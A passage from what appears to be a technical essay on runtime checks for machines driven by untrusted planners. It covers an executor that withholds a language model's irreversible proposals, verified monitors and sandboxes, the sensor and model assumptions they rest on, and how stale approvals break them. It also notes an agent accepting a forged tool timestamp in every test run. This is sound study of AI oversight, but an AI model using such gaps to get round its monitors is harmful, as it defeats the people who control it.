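where v is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. Suppose the sensors measure 1.1 metres of free space, but a pallet blocks part of the view and the error could be as large as 0.3 metres. Only 0.8 metres are then certain, and the system should refuse the command. It could also allow a slower one, since at 1 metre per second the robot needs only about 0.76 metres.

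More generally, an action must satisfy every constraint in every state of the world compatible with the readings. When the readings get worse, this set of states grows and the system permits fewer actions.

The margin is reliable only if the error bound is correct. A manufacturer's figure usually describes the ordinary inaccuracy of a working sensor under test conditions. A sensor that has frozen at its last value or points at the wrong object can be off by any amount. A large bound can also make a condition impossible to meet. If the speed sensor were accurate only to 0.12 metres per second, no reading could satisfy the limit of 0.1, and the belt would never start. A margin cannot be applied to values such as CLOSED, which have no threshold to shift.

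### Room for "unknown"

If a variable can only be true or false, the software has to set it to one of them even when it has no information. If the cable to a jam sensor breaks and the input falls to zero, the store may show `belt.jam` as false, and the condition passes. Engineers often wire safety sensors so that a lost signal counts as danger. The software equivalent is a third value, "unknown".

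The third value, UNKNOWN, makes the exact wording of a condition important. With a working door switch, `door.far == 'CLOSED'` and `door.far != 'OPEN'` give the same result. If the value is UNKNOWN, the first blocks the command and the second lets it through.

Even if software has a third value, "unknown", besides true and false, someone or something still has to notice that the evidence is missing. Stuxnet replayed readings that looked complete and normal, so such software would have accepted them as definite.

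### Which actions may go ahead on a guess

Huang and colleagues build their control scheme around this third value. In their main example, a rover at an uncrewed lunar base has to restore a power unit whose breaker keeps tripping because a module inside it has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it doesn't work. Other units that are still energized contain working modules, but pulling one out ruins the connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. Permission takes about five minutes to arrive and is available only until Earth sets.

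A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans the repair, and a separate program, the executor, decides which of its proposals to carry out. The executor keeps a table that marks each statement about the base as true, false or undecided. The table starts from trusted survey data, and after that only measurements can change it, not inventory entries or the planner's claims. After each action, the executor marks every expected effect as verified, refuted or unverified. An unverified effect sets its entry to undecided, even if the entry was true or false before.

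The executor then applies two rules:

- A reversible action may run if none of its preconditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may run only if all of its preconditions are known to be true.

The rules differ only in how they treat undecided preconditions. If the rover reaches for a module where the inventory lists one and the slot is empty, the attempt wastes a few seconds but shows that the inventory is wrong. The executor allows only one such attempt for each undecided statement and requires a measurement after a failure.

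An action counts as irreversible if no sequence of the robot's reversible actions can restore the state before it. This depends on what the robot itself can do. The rover can't replace a ruined connector, for example, even though an astronaut could. The rover's two irreversible operations are pulling a module out of an energized unit and handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination.

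### Choosing the cheapest evidence

When the planner proposes an irreversible action and some of its preconditions are undecided, the executor looks for the measurements that will settle them in the least time. If U is the set of undecided preconditions, it chooses measurements σ₁, …, σₖ to

minimize c(σ₁) + … + c(σₖ),

such that the measurements together cover all of U and each one starts before its deadline. U is small in practice, so the executor can simply try all the combinations.

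The time needed to get evidence varies greatly. Equipment telemetry takes no time, and reading the label on an item takes 5.7 seconds. Identifying an item that is already in the gripper takes 153.6 seconds, because the rover has to put it down, read the label and pick it up again. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. When the rover needs both a label and permission, the executor sends the request first if reading the label would make the request too late.

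If no combination can settle the question in time, or Earth refuses permission, the rover stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. Under their assumptions, they prove that no policy requiring verified preconditions could still have carried out the blocked action during that mission. A certified hold therefore gives people on Earth more information than an ordinary safe stop, which may only mean that the robot ran out of instructions.

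In the full simulation runs, the executor had to gather evidence before an irreversible action 19 times. In 17 of these cases, a single label reading was enough, which matched the proven minimum. However, the minimum doesn't include the time to get into position. On one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read a label. Putting the cargo back, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took more than eight minutes.

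### The theorem and its assumption

The study's Theorem 1 guarantees that the preconditions of an irreversible action are true at dispatch, whatever the planner and the inventory. It rests on Assumption 1, under which measurements are true and actions change only what their lists of effects mention. The executor's definite judgements about effects must also be correct. Facts in a declared set, such as breaker states and temperatures, can change by themselves, but not between a telemetry reading and the dispatch that immediately follows it. All other facts change only when the robot changes them.

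The proof shows by induction that the definite entries in the table are correct at every check. They are correct at the start because the initial data are trustworthy. A measurement writes a correct value. A judgement after an action either writes a correct value or sets the entry to undecided, so it never adds a wrong definite entry. The action changes only what is on its list of effects, so the other entries stay correct. Before every check, telemetry refreshes the facts that can change by themselves. The executor dispatches an irreversible action only if the table lists all of its preconditions as true, so they are true.

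The argument doesn't depend on the planner, so the planner can be arbitrarily bad. Anyone relying on the theorem has to examine the sensors instead. A stuck gripper that the table lists as open, a replayed value, or a wrong answer from an operator would each violate the assumption. Permission from Earth is a special case because the precondition is only that Earth has granted it, which remains true even if granting it was a mistake.

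### What the trials found

The researchers tested the rules in a simplified simulation that let them vary how often the planner made faulty proposals and how often the inventory was wrong. They counted an irreversible action as hazardous if the executor dispatched it while one of its preconditions was false. No hazardous action occurred in the 21,000 trials with true observations, even in those where every plan with an irreversible step was faulty or every inventory entry was false. Because the theorem predicts this outcome, the result mainly shows that the program implements the rules correctly.

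The comparison with a permissive rule is more informative. This rule lets irreversible actions run, too, as long as no precondition is known to be false. It led to hazardous actions in 7.4% to 8.3% of trials, depending on the planner's fault rate. The researchers replayed all 2,033 trials in which the permissive rule had caused one:

| Why the executor didn't know that the precondition was false | Trials |
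|---|---|
| It had never judged the precondition | 1,405 |
| An inconclusive judgement had left the precondition undecided | 616 |
| A wrong inventory entry had supplied the precondition | 12 |

The faults injected into the planner caused none of the false preconditions. Almost all of the danger came from missing evidence, and very little from wrong records.

The team also ran 58 full simulations with the language model as the planner and a physics simulator for the rover. While working normally, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23, and no hazardous action occurred. In 36 runs with the permissive rule, the executor carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight of them were hazardous. Six of these were handovers onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on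 the ground.

A stricter rule, which requires known-true preconditions for every action, was just as safe in these tests but slower. Its median run on the harder missions took 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run of the same mission, compared with 1.10 for the two-part rule. The rover could also get stuck under the strict rule, because it needs an empty gripper to read a label but can't put an item down until it knows that the spot is free. With true observations, 328 trials of the strict rule ran out of planner calls, nearly always while the state of the gripper or the item in it was undecided. No trials of the two-part rule ran out.

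### When the readings are wrong

Huang and colleagues also measured what happens when observations are false. They flipped each sensed value at random with a fixed probability:

| Error rate of the observations | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

These numbers are low because a false reading is dangerous only if it makes a precondition of an irreversible action look true. On the simulated rover, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72%) were wrong, which is well below 5%. However, 5,000 trials without a failure do not rule out rare failures.

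Error rates differed widely between sensors, with an average of 0.72%. Most of the values were label readings, of which 0.57% were wrong. The camera reading that shows whether the gripper is holding anything was wrong in three of 64 cases, or 4.7%, close to the rate at which hazardous actions appeared. The rover ran its slow check of an item in the gripper only twice, and one result was wrong. This check can identify the cargo before an irreversible handover. Two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but for a real machine, engineers would need a separate rate for each sensor that an irreversible action depends on.

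The random flips were also independent. On a real moon base, the low sun could cast one shadow across several labels and make all their readings wrong at once. Huang and colleagues leave such correlated errors to later work.

### The stopped clock

The researchers stopped the mission clock while the language model was running, so that the results wouldn't depend on the speed of their computers. The median planner call took 16.1 seconds, and the median total per run was 744 seconds. For comparison, the median mission time on the nine harder missions was 991 seconds.

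This doesn't affect Theorem 1, because the executor checks the table at dispatch, however long the planner has taken. But it probably makes the completion rates too optimistic. In most of the missions Earth sets after 925 seconds, so a request for permission must go out within about 616 seconds. If the clock ran during planning, the planning alone could take longer than that in a typical run. The rover would then enter a safe hold instead of completing the repair.

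Questions about camera images took a median of 18.5 seconds to answer, while the mission clock advanced by only 0.02 seconds. This matters little at an uncrewed base, where few things move unless the rover moves them. At the assembly station, a person could walk up to the belt and reach in during that time. The executor would have to check hands and doors again immediately before each dispatch, and camera questions that take 18 seconds to answer are too slow for that. Even with fast sensors, the theorem covers only the moment of dispatch, and the operator may still open the door before the belt moves.

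### Reversible on paper

In the station's planning model, RESUME looks reversible because STOP stops the belt again. The part of the rule that permits reversible actions would therefore allow RESUME while the far door's state is undecided.

Huang and colleagues' model assumes that a reversible action with a false precondition aborts and leaves everything as it was. This is reasonable for a gripper that closes on an empty slot, but a conveyor doesn't abort when someone's hand is in it, and STOP doesn't undo the injury.

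The assumption had exceptions even in the lunar simulation. Picking up and putting down items counted as reversible, but the rover dropped an item 10 times in 196 attempts, and it couldn't pick anything up from the ground. Five of the 58 runs ended because an item had come to rest where the rover couldn't retrieve it.

Engineers should therefore classify a command by the worst result it could have if a precondition is false, not by what it normally does. By that standard, every command that starts a movement near people needs preconditions known to be true. A guess is enough for commands such as moving an empty gripper inside a locked enclosure, taking another camera image or asking the operator to look again.

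## Testing the model that links the conditions to a safe outcome

Even if the list of conditions is complete and the readings are true, the outcome depends on how the physical system behaves once the machine moves. Designers describe that behaviour in an environment model, a set of assumptions such as "the belt coasts for at most two centimetres" or "the vehicle brakes at two metres per second squared", and better sensors don't make up for wrong assumptions.

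### A true condition and a collision

Suppose a warehouse vehicle is driving towards a shelf at speed v, with a free distance d in front of it. Once per control cycle, its controller chooses between accelerating at a rate A and braking at a rate b. It then can't change its choice until the next cycle, which begins after a time ε. The vehicle may accelerate for one more cycle if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

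The term v²/(2b) is the distance the vehicle needs to stop from its present speed. The last bracket, Aε²/2 + εv, is the distance it covers while accelerating for one cycle. That distance counts once for the ground covered and A/b times more because the vehicle is faster at the end of the cycle and takes longer to stop. The second part follows from the braking distance at the new speed, v + Aε:

(v + Aε)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).

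Or's formula for the warehouse robot is the special case A = 0, with a safety margin added.

At v = 2 m/s, with A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the vehicle needs 1 + 1.5 × 0.205 metres, or about 1.31 metres. On a slippery floor where it brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 + 2 × 0.205 = 2.41 metres. If the software still uses 2 m/s² and the shelf is just over 1.31 metres away, the check passes. The vehicle speeds up to 2.1 m/s, brakes as hard as it can and hits the shelf at about 1.5 m/s. The readings and arithmetic were correct, but the braking value was wrong. Jackson's lift with the worn brake fails in the same way.

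### Proving the condition for every run

No set of test drives can cover every speed, distance and sequence of decisions, but a proof can. The vehicle is a hybrid system, which means that it mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a logic for such systems and a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, that checks proofs in it. Safety claims have the form

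P → [α]Q,

which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of the system α. This resembles Hoare's {P} action {Q}, except that α can contain differential equations. With D for the distance required above, one cycle of the vehicle looks like this:

```
( (?d > D; a := A)  ∪  a := −b  ∪  (?v = 0; a := 0) );
t := 0;
{ d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
```

The sign ∪ separates alternatives, and a question mark introduces a test that must succeed for a run to continue. The controller may accelerate if d exceeds D, brake at any time, or stand still once the vehicle has stopped. The last line describes the motion. The distance shrinks at the rate v, the speed changes at the rate a, and the controller runs again within time ε. The full model repeats this cycle any number of times.

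The model does not specify which permitted option the controller picks, so the proof holds for any planner whose commands pass the test, including a language model. The motion may end after any duration up to ε, so "after every run" covers every instant of the drive, not just its end.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true through each cycle and implies safety. The invariant here is that the vehicle can still stop in time, meaning that the reserve r = d − v²/(2b) is positive.

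- At the start, r > 0 because P includes it.
- The invariant implies safety because v²/(2b) is never negative, so d is positive whenever r is.
- If the vehicle accelerates for a time t, r falls by (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + tv). This amount is largest at t = ε, and the test d > D ensures that r was larger than that.
- If the vehicle brakes, d falls at the rate v. The term v²/(2b) falls at the same rate, since its derivative is 2v(−b)/(2b) = −v, so r stays constant.
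- If the vehicle stands still, nothing changes.

The braking step of the proof fails on the slippery floor. The vehicle actually brakes at 1 m/s², but the model assumes b = 2 m/s², so v²/(2b) falls at only half the rate of d, and the vehicle loses half a metre of reserve for every metre it travels. If the vehicle brakes harder than b, the reserve grows, so the proof also works under the weaker assumption that the vehicle brakes at b or more.

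Writing a proof exposes some of the assumptions it depends on. Platzer uses the example of a bouncing ball that starts at height H and is expected to stay between the floor and H. This claim is false without further assumptions, because someone might throw the ball upwards at the start. Platzer therefore adds that the initial speed is zero and that gravity pulls downwards, and also assumes, for simplicity, that the ball loses no energy when it bounces. The prover verifies this version, but real balls lose energy when they bounce. Platzer points out that renaming the file from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` and proving it again would not make any car safer.

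### Deriving a runtime check from the proof

It is hard to show in advance that a model will fit a machine in all circumstances. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead uses software to check during operation whether the current run still fits the model.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Every ε seconds the controller sets a flow f, which is positive when water runs in. The model permits flows from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level and m the maximum. An obvious runtime check would be x ≤ m, but it fails only when the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead derives a check on two successive readings, the old level x and the new level x⁺, together with the flow f⁺ and the elapsed time t⁺:

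1. Engineers prove that all runs of the model are safe.
2. The prover then starts from a different claim, that at least one run of the model leads from the old reading to the new one.
3. It reduces "any number of cycles" to a single cycle, since the software will repeat the check every cycle.
4. It replaces the differential equation with its solution, x + f⁺t⁺, and the unknown flow and duration with the observed ones.
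5. It removes everything that it can prove to be true in all cases. The remaining formulas depend on the readings, so the software has to check them during operation.

For the tank, these are

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The slow logical work happens before operation, so during operation the software only evaluates a few comparisons. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9.5 litres and the cycle lasts one second. The controller may add up to 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4 litres per second, the next reading should be 9.9 litres. A reading of 10 litres fails the check, although nothing has spilled.

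One could write such a check by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer show how easy it is to make a mistake. For example, the program resets its timer with t := 0, but the timer has advanced by the second reading, so testing for t⁺ = 0 would be wrong.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | When it runs | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the actuators | The controller chose an action that the proved model does not permit. |
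| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the actuators | The plant could become unsafe before the next cycle if it deviates from the model as far as the designers think possible. |
| Model monitor | After each cycle | No run of the model explains the last two readings. |

The controller monitor is the closest to an admission check. The model monitor tests the assumptions about the plant, which an admission check does not do.

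### What a pass and a failure mean

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the current state is safe if engineers have proved the model safe, the first state satisfied P, and every pair of successive readings since then has passed the model monitor. The readings must include every variable that the model changes, and any safety-relevant quantity that is constant in the model must stay constant in reality. They offer no guarantee if the system doesn't fit the model. To cover the time between readings, the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the real plant can deviate from the model. Without that limit, the monitor still detects deviations, but only when it samples.

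When a run fails the model monitor, the proof no longer applies to it. The failure doesn't show the cause, which could be a wrong control action, an inaccurate sensor, or use of the machine outside its intended conditions. The failure may also be harmless. For example, a real ball fails the monitor that KeYmaera X derives from Platzer's model because it loses energy with each bounce, but this loss only keeps the ball further below the height limit. Frequent failures are a reason to revise the model.

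On the slippery floor, a model monitor would detect the problem quickly but too late. The vehicle passes the distance check at 1.31 metres and accelerates for one cycle as predicted. In the next cycle it brakes, and its speed should fall from 2.1 to 1.9 m/s but falls only to 2.0, so the monitor reports a violation. By then the shelf is 0.9 metres away, and the vehicle needs two metres to stop.

Predicting one cycle ahead doesn't solve this either. Weak brakes have no effect while the vehicle is accelerating, so the prediction, calculated with b = 2, still shows a positive reserve. Once the vehicle is braking, the controller has nothing better to switch to. A later theorem by the same researchers shows that a backup controller can preserve safety after a violation, but only if it takes over from the last state that fitted the model and the plant then behaves as modelled. Here the backup action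 is braking, which is modelled incorrectly. The designers must include the weaker brakes in the model before proving it safe, so that D is large enough from the start.

### Allowing for imprecise readings

Sensor error would make a check of an exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ fail constantly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore assumes that each reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. The monitor passes if at least one pair of possible true values within that range fits the model. The controller's action must be safe for every possible true value in that range, as with Or's warehouse robot. A similar rule allows for actuators that carry out commands imprecisely.

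Comparing only consecutive readings misses slow drift. Suppose an object moves at a constant but unknown speed and the sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s. Two correct readings can differ by up to 0.2 m/s, so readings of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.72 m/s pass both comparisons, but no constant speed fits all three. The first reading puts the speed between 0.40 and 0.60 m/s, the second narrows this to between 0.48 and 0.60, and the third requires at least 0.62. Mitsch and Platzer add an estimator that stores this range and narrows it with each reading. It detects the drift at the third reading without storing the earlier ones.

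Monitors with uncertain sensors were tested in simulations, mostly with 100 runs of 50 cycles each. For a train controller, every step that the monitor accepted fitted the model, and it accepted 98% of the steps that it should have. For the water tank, 94% of the accepted steps fitted the model, and the monitor accepted 93% of the steps that it should have. The 6% of accepted steps that did not fit are less alarming than they sound, because the controller has already kept a margin for every true value that the readings allow. But the simulated sensor errors were independent from one step to the next, so these results provide little evidence about drift.

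### From the proved model to machine code

Programmers can introduce errors when they turn a correct monitor formula into software. The proof uses exact real numbers, whereas a processor rounds and can overflow. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automates this translation, with a proof that each stage is correct. The pipeline takes a model proved in KeYmaera X and generates a sandbox, a program that surrounds an untrusted controller and replaces any command that fails the controller monitor. The pipeline then represents each number by a lower and an upper bound in 32-bit integers. If the bounds are too wide to settle a comparison, the result is "unknown", which the sandbox treats as a failure. Finally, a verified compiler, CakeML, produces the machine code.

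The team tried it on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot may drive for another cycle if d ≥ εV, where d is the sensor reading, ε is the maximum cycle time and V is the robot's top speed. At 25 centimetres per second and a cycle of up to 220 milliseconds, εV is 5.5 centimetres. The condition is simpler than the braking formula because the model assumes the robot stops instantly. The real robot needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from full speed, and the team included this distance in the sensor reading.

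The model monitor is also looser than in the tank example. It requires the robot only to keep enough distance for the rest of the cycle (d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)), not to follow the predicted path exactly, so deviations that don't matter for the safety proof cause no alarms.

The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One controller was correct, and another was deliberately made to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. In simulations with large disturbances or an obstacle that moved maliciously, the monitor reported that the environment no longer fitted the model. After such a report, the program hands control back to the user's own code, which can try to keep the robot safe, but Bohrer and colleagues don't guarantee that it will.

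The guarantee for the machine code also depends on the soundness of the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), the arithmetic solvers and a hand-written parser. The untrusted controller must not be able to write to the sandbox's memory. The sensor drivers must return correct values, which is probably the weakest point because the laser detected obstacles only about 94% of the time under typical indoor conditions. The 2.5-centimetre stopping distance is also an assumption about the brakes and the floor, like b in the vehicle example.

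### Which assumptions researchers state

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, surveyed the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They distinguish a guarantee about a model from one about a real system and define the step between them as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x is the data and other material used to build it, w is the real system, e is its environment, and u is all four together. If the guarantee Ĝ holds for the model and the assumptions A hold for u, the guarantee G holds in the world. For the vehicle, Ĝ is the guarantee proved with b = 2, x includes the brake tests that gave this number, and A includes the assumption that the vehicle brakes at least that well wherever it drives. On the wet floor, Ĝ is still true but A is false, so G no longer follows.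 The scheme resembles Zave and Jackson's S, W ⊨ R, but it includes x, so the argument also covers where the numbers came from.

The researchers collected 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation. They left out papers without an obvious guarantee and papers similar to ones they already had. From these they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand. An assumption could have several labels, which gave 637 labels in all:

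| Kind of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Modelling, such as the form of the equations or how well they fit the plant | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other agents, faults and simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as actuator limits, timing and the starting state | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Within the modelling group, 35.5% of all labels concerned the chosen mathematical abstraction and 14.3% concerned whether the model fits the real plant. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Sensing and perception rarely appeared among the assumptions behind safety guarantees, even though any braking rule can fail if the system misses an obstacle. Many safety guarantees also held only for certain starting states. The vehicle's proof, for example, doesn't apply if the vehicle is already too close to an obstacle to stop when the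 software starts.

These counts cover what authors wrote down, not what they tested. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may explain some omissions, that some assumptions counted under the abstraction label may belong elsewhere, and that their sample may not represent deployed systems. Still, an assumption has to be written down before anyone can monitor it. Li and colleagues recommend that authors state their assumptions about sensors and show how their results change when those assumptions are weaker. For the vehicle, doing the same with the braking rate takes only a few lines.

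### Choosing the number for the brakes

The vehicle's designers can set b for the worst floor they expect, have the vehicle estimate it while driving, or learn a model of the brakes from data.

**Worst case.** The required distance falls as b rises, so the lowest plausible braking rate is the safe choice. (For A and ε it is the highest plausible value.) At 2 m/s, with the other values unchanged, the choice has a large effect:

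| Assumed braking rate | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.31 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.68 m |
| 1 m/s² | 2.41 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.62 m |

For comparison, doubling the cycle time to 0.2 seconds at b = 2 raises the distance only to 1.63 metres. Choosing b = 1 adds 1.1 metres to the space the vehicle needs on every dry floor, and may leave it unable to use narrow aisles. This problem is easy to see, because the vehicle repeatedly fails to accelerate. Braking that is weaker than the model assumes is harder to notice in advance. If someone spills oil and the braking rate drops to 0.5 m/s², a vehicle that has not yet braked on the oil still passes the check, and the first sign of trouble is a stop that takes too long. A model that assumes exactly 1 m/s² would also trigger an alarm on every dry floor, where the vehicle brakes harder, so the designers should write "at least 1".

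The vehicle can estimate its braking rate while driving by comparing its speed before and after braking. If each speed reading is accurate to 0.01 m/s, two readings 0.1 seconds apart give the rate to within 0.2 m/s². For a measured rate of 2 m/s², the software should then use 1.8 m/s², which requires 1.43 metres at 2 m/s, almost a metre less than with the worst-case value. Braking for half a second would reduce the error to 0.04 m/s², but it would also halve the vehicle's speed, so frequent tests would make journeys longer.

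The estimate describes the floor the vehicle has just crossed, and a puddle in front of the shelf may have very different grip. If the software also assumes that the braking rate is constant, it can keep narrowing the range of possible values, as Mitsch and Platzer do for speed. It can then detect a change of floor when no value fits all the readings, but only after the vehicle has braked on the new floor. An estimator that gradually gives old readings less weight adapts to the change instead, and may never report it.

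**Learned models with statistical bounds.** A learned model might predict the stopping distance from the speed, the load and a camera image of the floor. It could detect a puddle before the vehicle reaches it, but it can be wrong in ways that no equation describes. Engineers therefore attach a statistical bound. Li and colleagues recommend stating two numbers, the share α of runs in which the guarantee may fail and the risk δ that the collected data were misleading:

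Pr[ Pr[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability refers to collecting the data and the inner one to operating the system. Suppose engineers fix a model and then make 299 independent test stops, and the vehicle never needs more room than predicted. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. The engineers can then claim α = 1% with δ = 5%. To claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at the same δ, they would need 2,995 stops without a failure. That rate would still allow about one failure a day in a warehouse where vehicles make 1,000 stops daily.

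The bound is valid only if operating conditions resemble those in the tests, an assumption that Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift". Tests on dry floors don't show how the model performs on wet ones. Failures may also be concentrated in one situation. If fewer than 1% of stops are on wet floors, a model that is wrong on every wet floor can still meet the 1% bound. Because the bound permits some failures, a single collision doesn't contradict it. Engineers have to count failures over many stops, separately for wet and dry floors, or test whether the camera images have started to differ from those in the original data.

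The designers can combine these approaches by starting from the worst-case value and allowing estimates or a learned model only to make the check stricter. If the camera detects oil, the software lowers b from 1 to 0.5. If the camera misses the oil, the check is as strict as it would be without a camera. However, the vehicle still needs 2.41 metres on a dry floor. To reduce that distance, the designers have to let an estimate raise b, and a wrong estimate can then cause a collision that the worst-case value would have prevented.

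## Working out how long an approval stays valid

Even with a complete list of conditions, true readings and a sound model, a check can fail because the plant changes before the command takes effect. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a condition and then relies on the result after the condition has changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, a privileged Unix program that checks whether a user may access a file and then opens the file by name. Between these steps, an attacker can make the name point to a different file.

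A machine can have this problem without an attacker. An operator who pauses the line just after the check causes it for RESUME by accident.

### How slow decisions widen the gap

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports the time from a robot's observation to its next action on 74 matched tasks. The median was 0.11 seconds for a specialised robot policy and 31.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 17 centimetres in 0.11 seconds and 48 metres in 31.9 seconds.

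Checking an action can take almost as long as choosing it. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) describes an assembly robot that needs about 30 seconds from instruction to execution. One model takes 17.7 seconds to select an action, and another takes about 13 seconds to check it.

Faster answers tend to be worse. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026), the small language model Qwen3-4B read corridor signs for a simulated robot. When the model answered immediately, the robot entered a closed corridor in 25% of runs. Full reasoning reduced the rate to 1%, but an answer could take most of a minute on the robot's computer. Designers who need the better decision therefore have to account for how old it is when the robot acts on it.

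### Counting age from the measurement

Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to approve a command, and the system accepts approvals up to five seconds old. If the system measures age from the verdict and sends the command one second later, it treats the approval as one second old, although the observation behind it is 21 seconds old. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, therefore measure an approval's age from the observation to the moment the action takes effect.

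Kopetz and Steiner (2024), in *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide this interval into sensor delay, computation time and actuator delay. In their example, a car travels at 25 m/s towards a rock 100 metres away. Braking at 3.125 m/s² would stop it just in time, but the computer takes one second to calculate this. By then the rock is only 75 metres away, and the car, braking at that rate, hits it at about 45 km/h.

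Their remedy is to project the reading forward before calculating. If the software knows that the brakes will act in one second, it can base its calculation on the 75 metres that will remain and brake at 4.17 m/s². This suits a controller with a fixed cycle much better than a language model, because nobody knows in advance when the model will answer. In *AgentRoboCritic*, for example, GPT-6 Astra's median delay per run was between 4.8 and 46.8 seconds for the middle half of the tasks.

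Measuring a reading's age also depends on good clocks. If the reading is timestamped on arrival at the central store, the measured age leaves out the time it took to travel from the sensor. If the sensor adds the timestamp, its clock must agree with the clock used for the check, and the system should add the largest possible difference between the two clocks to the age.

Software outside the model should calculate an approval's age, using a clock that the model can't change, because agents are poor at tracking time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents handle elapsed time badly when deciding whether to look something up again, even when given explicit information about the time. In tests for *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an agent accepted a forged time from a tool in all 15 runs.

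### The lifetime formula

Let L be an upper limit, r the reading, ε the largest sensor error and c the fastest rate at which the true value can rise. At the measurement, the true value is at most r + ε. After a time t it is at most r + ε + ct. It therefore stays within the limit as long as

t ≤ (L − r − ε)/c.

Suppose an agent wants to open a valve to a hydraulic hose that can take 250 bar. The gauge reads 238 bar and is accurate to within 3 bar, and the pump can raise the pressure by at most 2 bar per second. The approval lasts (250 − 238 − 3)/2 = 4.5 seconds from the reading. If the command arrives six seconds after the reading, the pressure could be as high as 238 + 3 + 12 = 253 bar, so the system must refuse the command even though the pressure may well have stayed at 238.

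The same hose gives very different lifetimes at other readings:

| Reading | Lifetime of the approval |
|---|---|
| 220 bar | 13.5 s |
| 238 bar | 4.5 s |
| 246 bar | 0.5 s |
| 248 bar | None, since the pressure may already be 251 bar |

The approval's lifetime has to cover all the time until the command takes effect. If the valve takes half a second to react, the last check must refuse commands based on a reading more than four seconds old. If the hose then stays connected for two seconds, that limit drops to two seconds. This assumes that opening the valve doesn't make the pressure rise faster.

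Like the warehouse vehicle's braking rate, c must be a worst-case value, here the fastest the pump can raise the pressure in a closed line. If someone later fits a pump that can add 6 bar per second, the 4.5 seconds shrink to 1.5, and operators can't tell this from the gauge reading.

Engineers of real-time systems have long used this reasoning with a permitted error in place of the margin. Lee (2010), in *Real-Time Entities and Images*, gives these figures for an engine controller:

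| Quantity | Fastest change | Permitted error | Reading usable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston position | 6,000 rpm | 0.1° | 3 microseconds |
| Accelerator pedal | 100% per second | 1% | 10 milliseconds |
| Engine load | 50% per second | 1% | 20 milliseconds |
| Oil temperature | 10% per minute | 1% | 6 seconds |

A decision that takes 31.9 seconds is longer than any of these periods. Control researchers use the calculation in reverse to schedule their updates. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020), for instance, derives the longest time a controller may wait before recomputing its command.

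When a store receives copies at intervals, part of a value's lifetime passes before anyone reads it. According to Kopetz and Puschner (2024), in *Real-Time System Modeling 2*, software may use a stored value at any time only if the value's lifetime exceeds the update period plus the copying delay. If the store receives the pressure every two seconds and each copy takes half a second, a value can be 2.5 seconds old when the check reads it. At 238 bar, that leaves two seconds of the lifetime for everything else.

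When an action has several conditions, the approval expires with the first reading to expire, so the order of the measurements matters. He and Yu (2026), in *Before Agents Act*, give the example of an agent that replaces a failed database. It needs three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Time to get it | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the cluster | 1.2 s | 30 s |
| Delay of the standby copy | 1.2 s | 5 s |
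| Proof that the old database is cut off | 6.0 s | 10 s |

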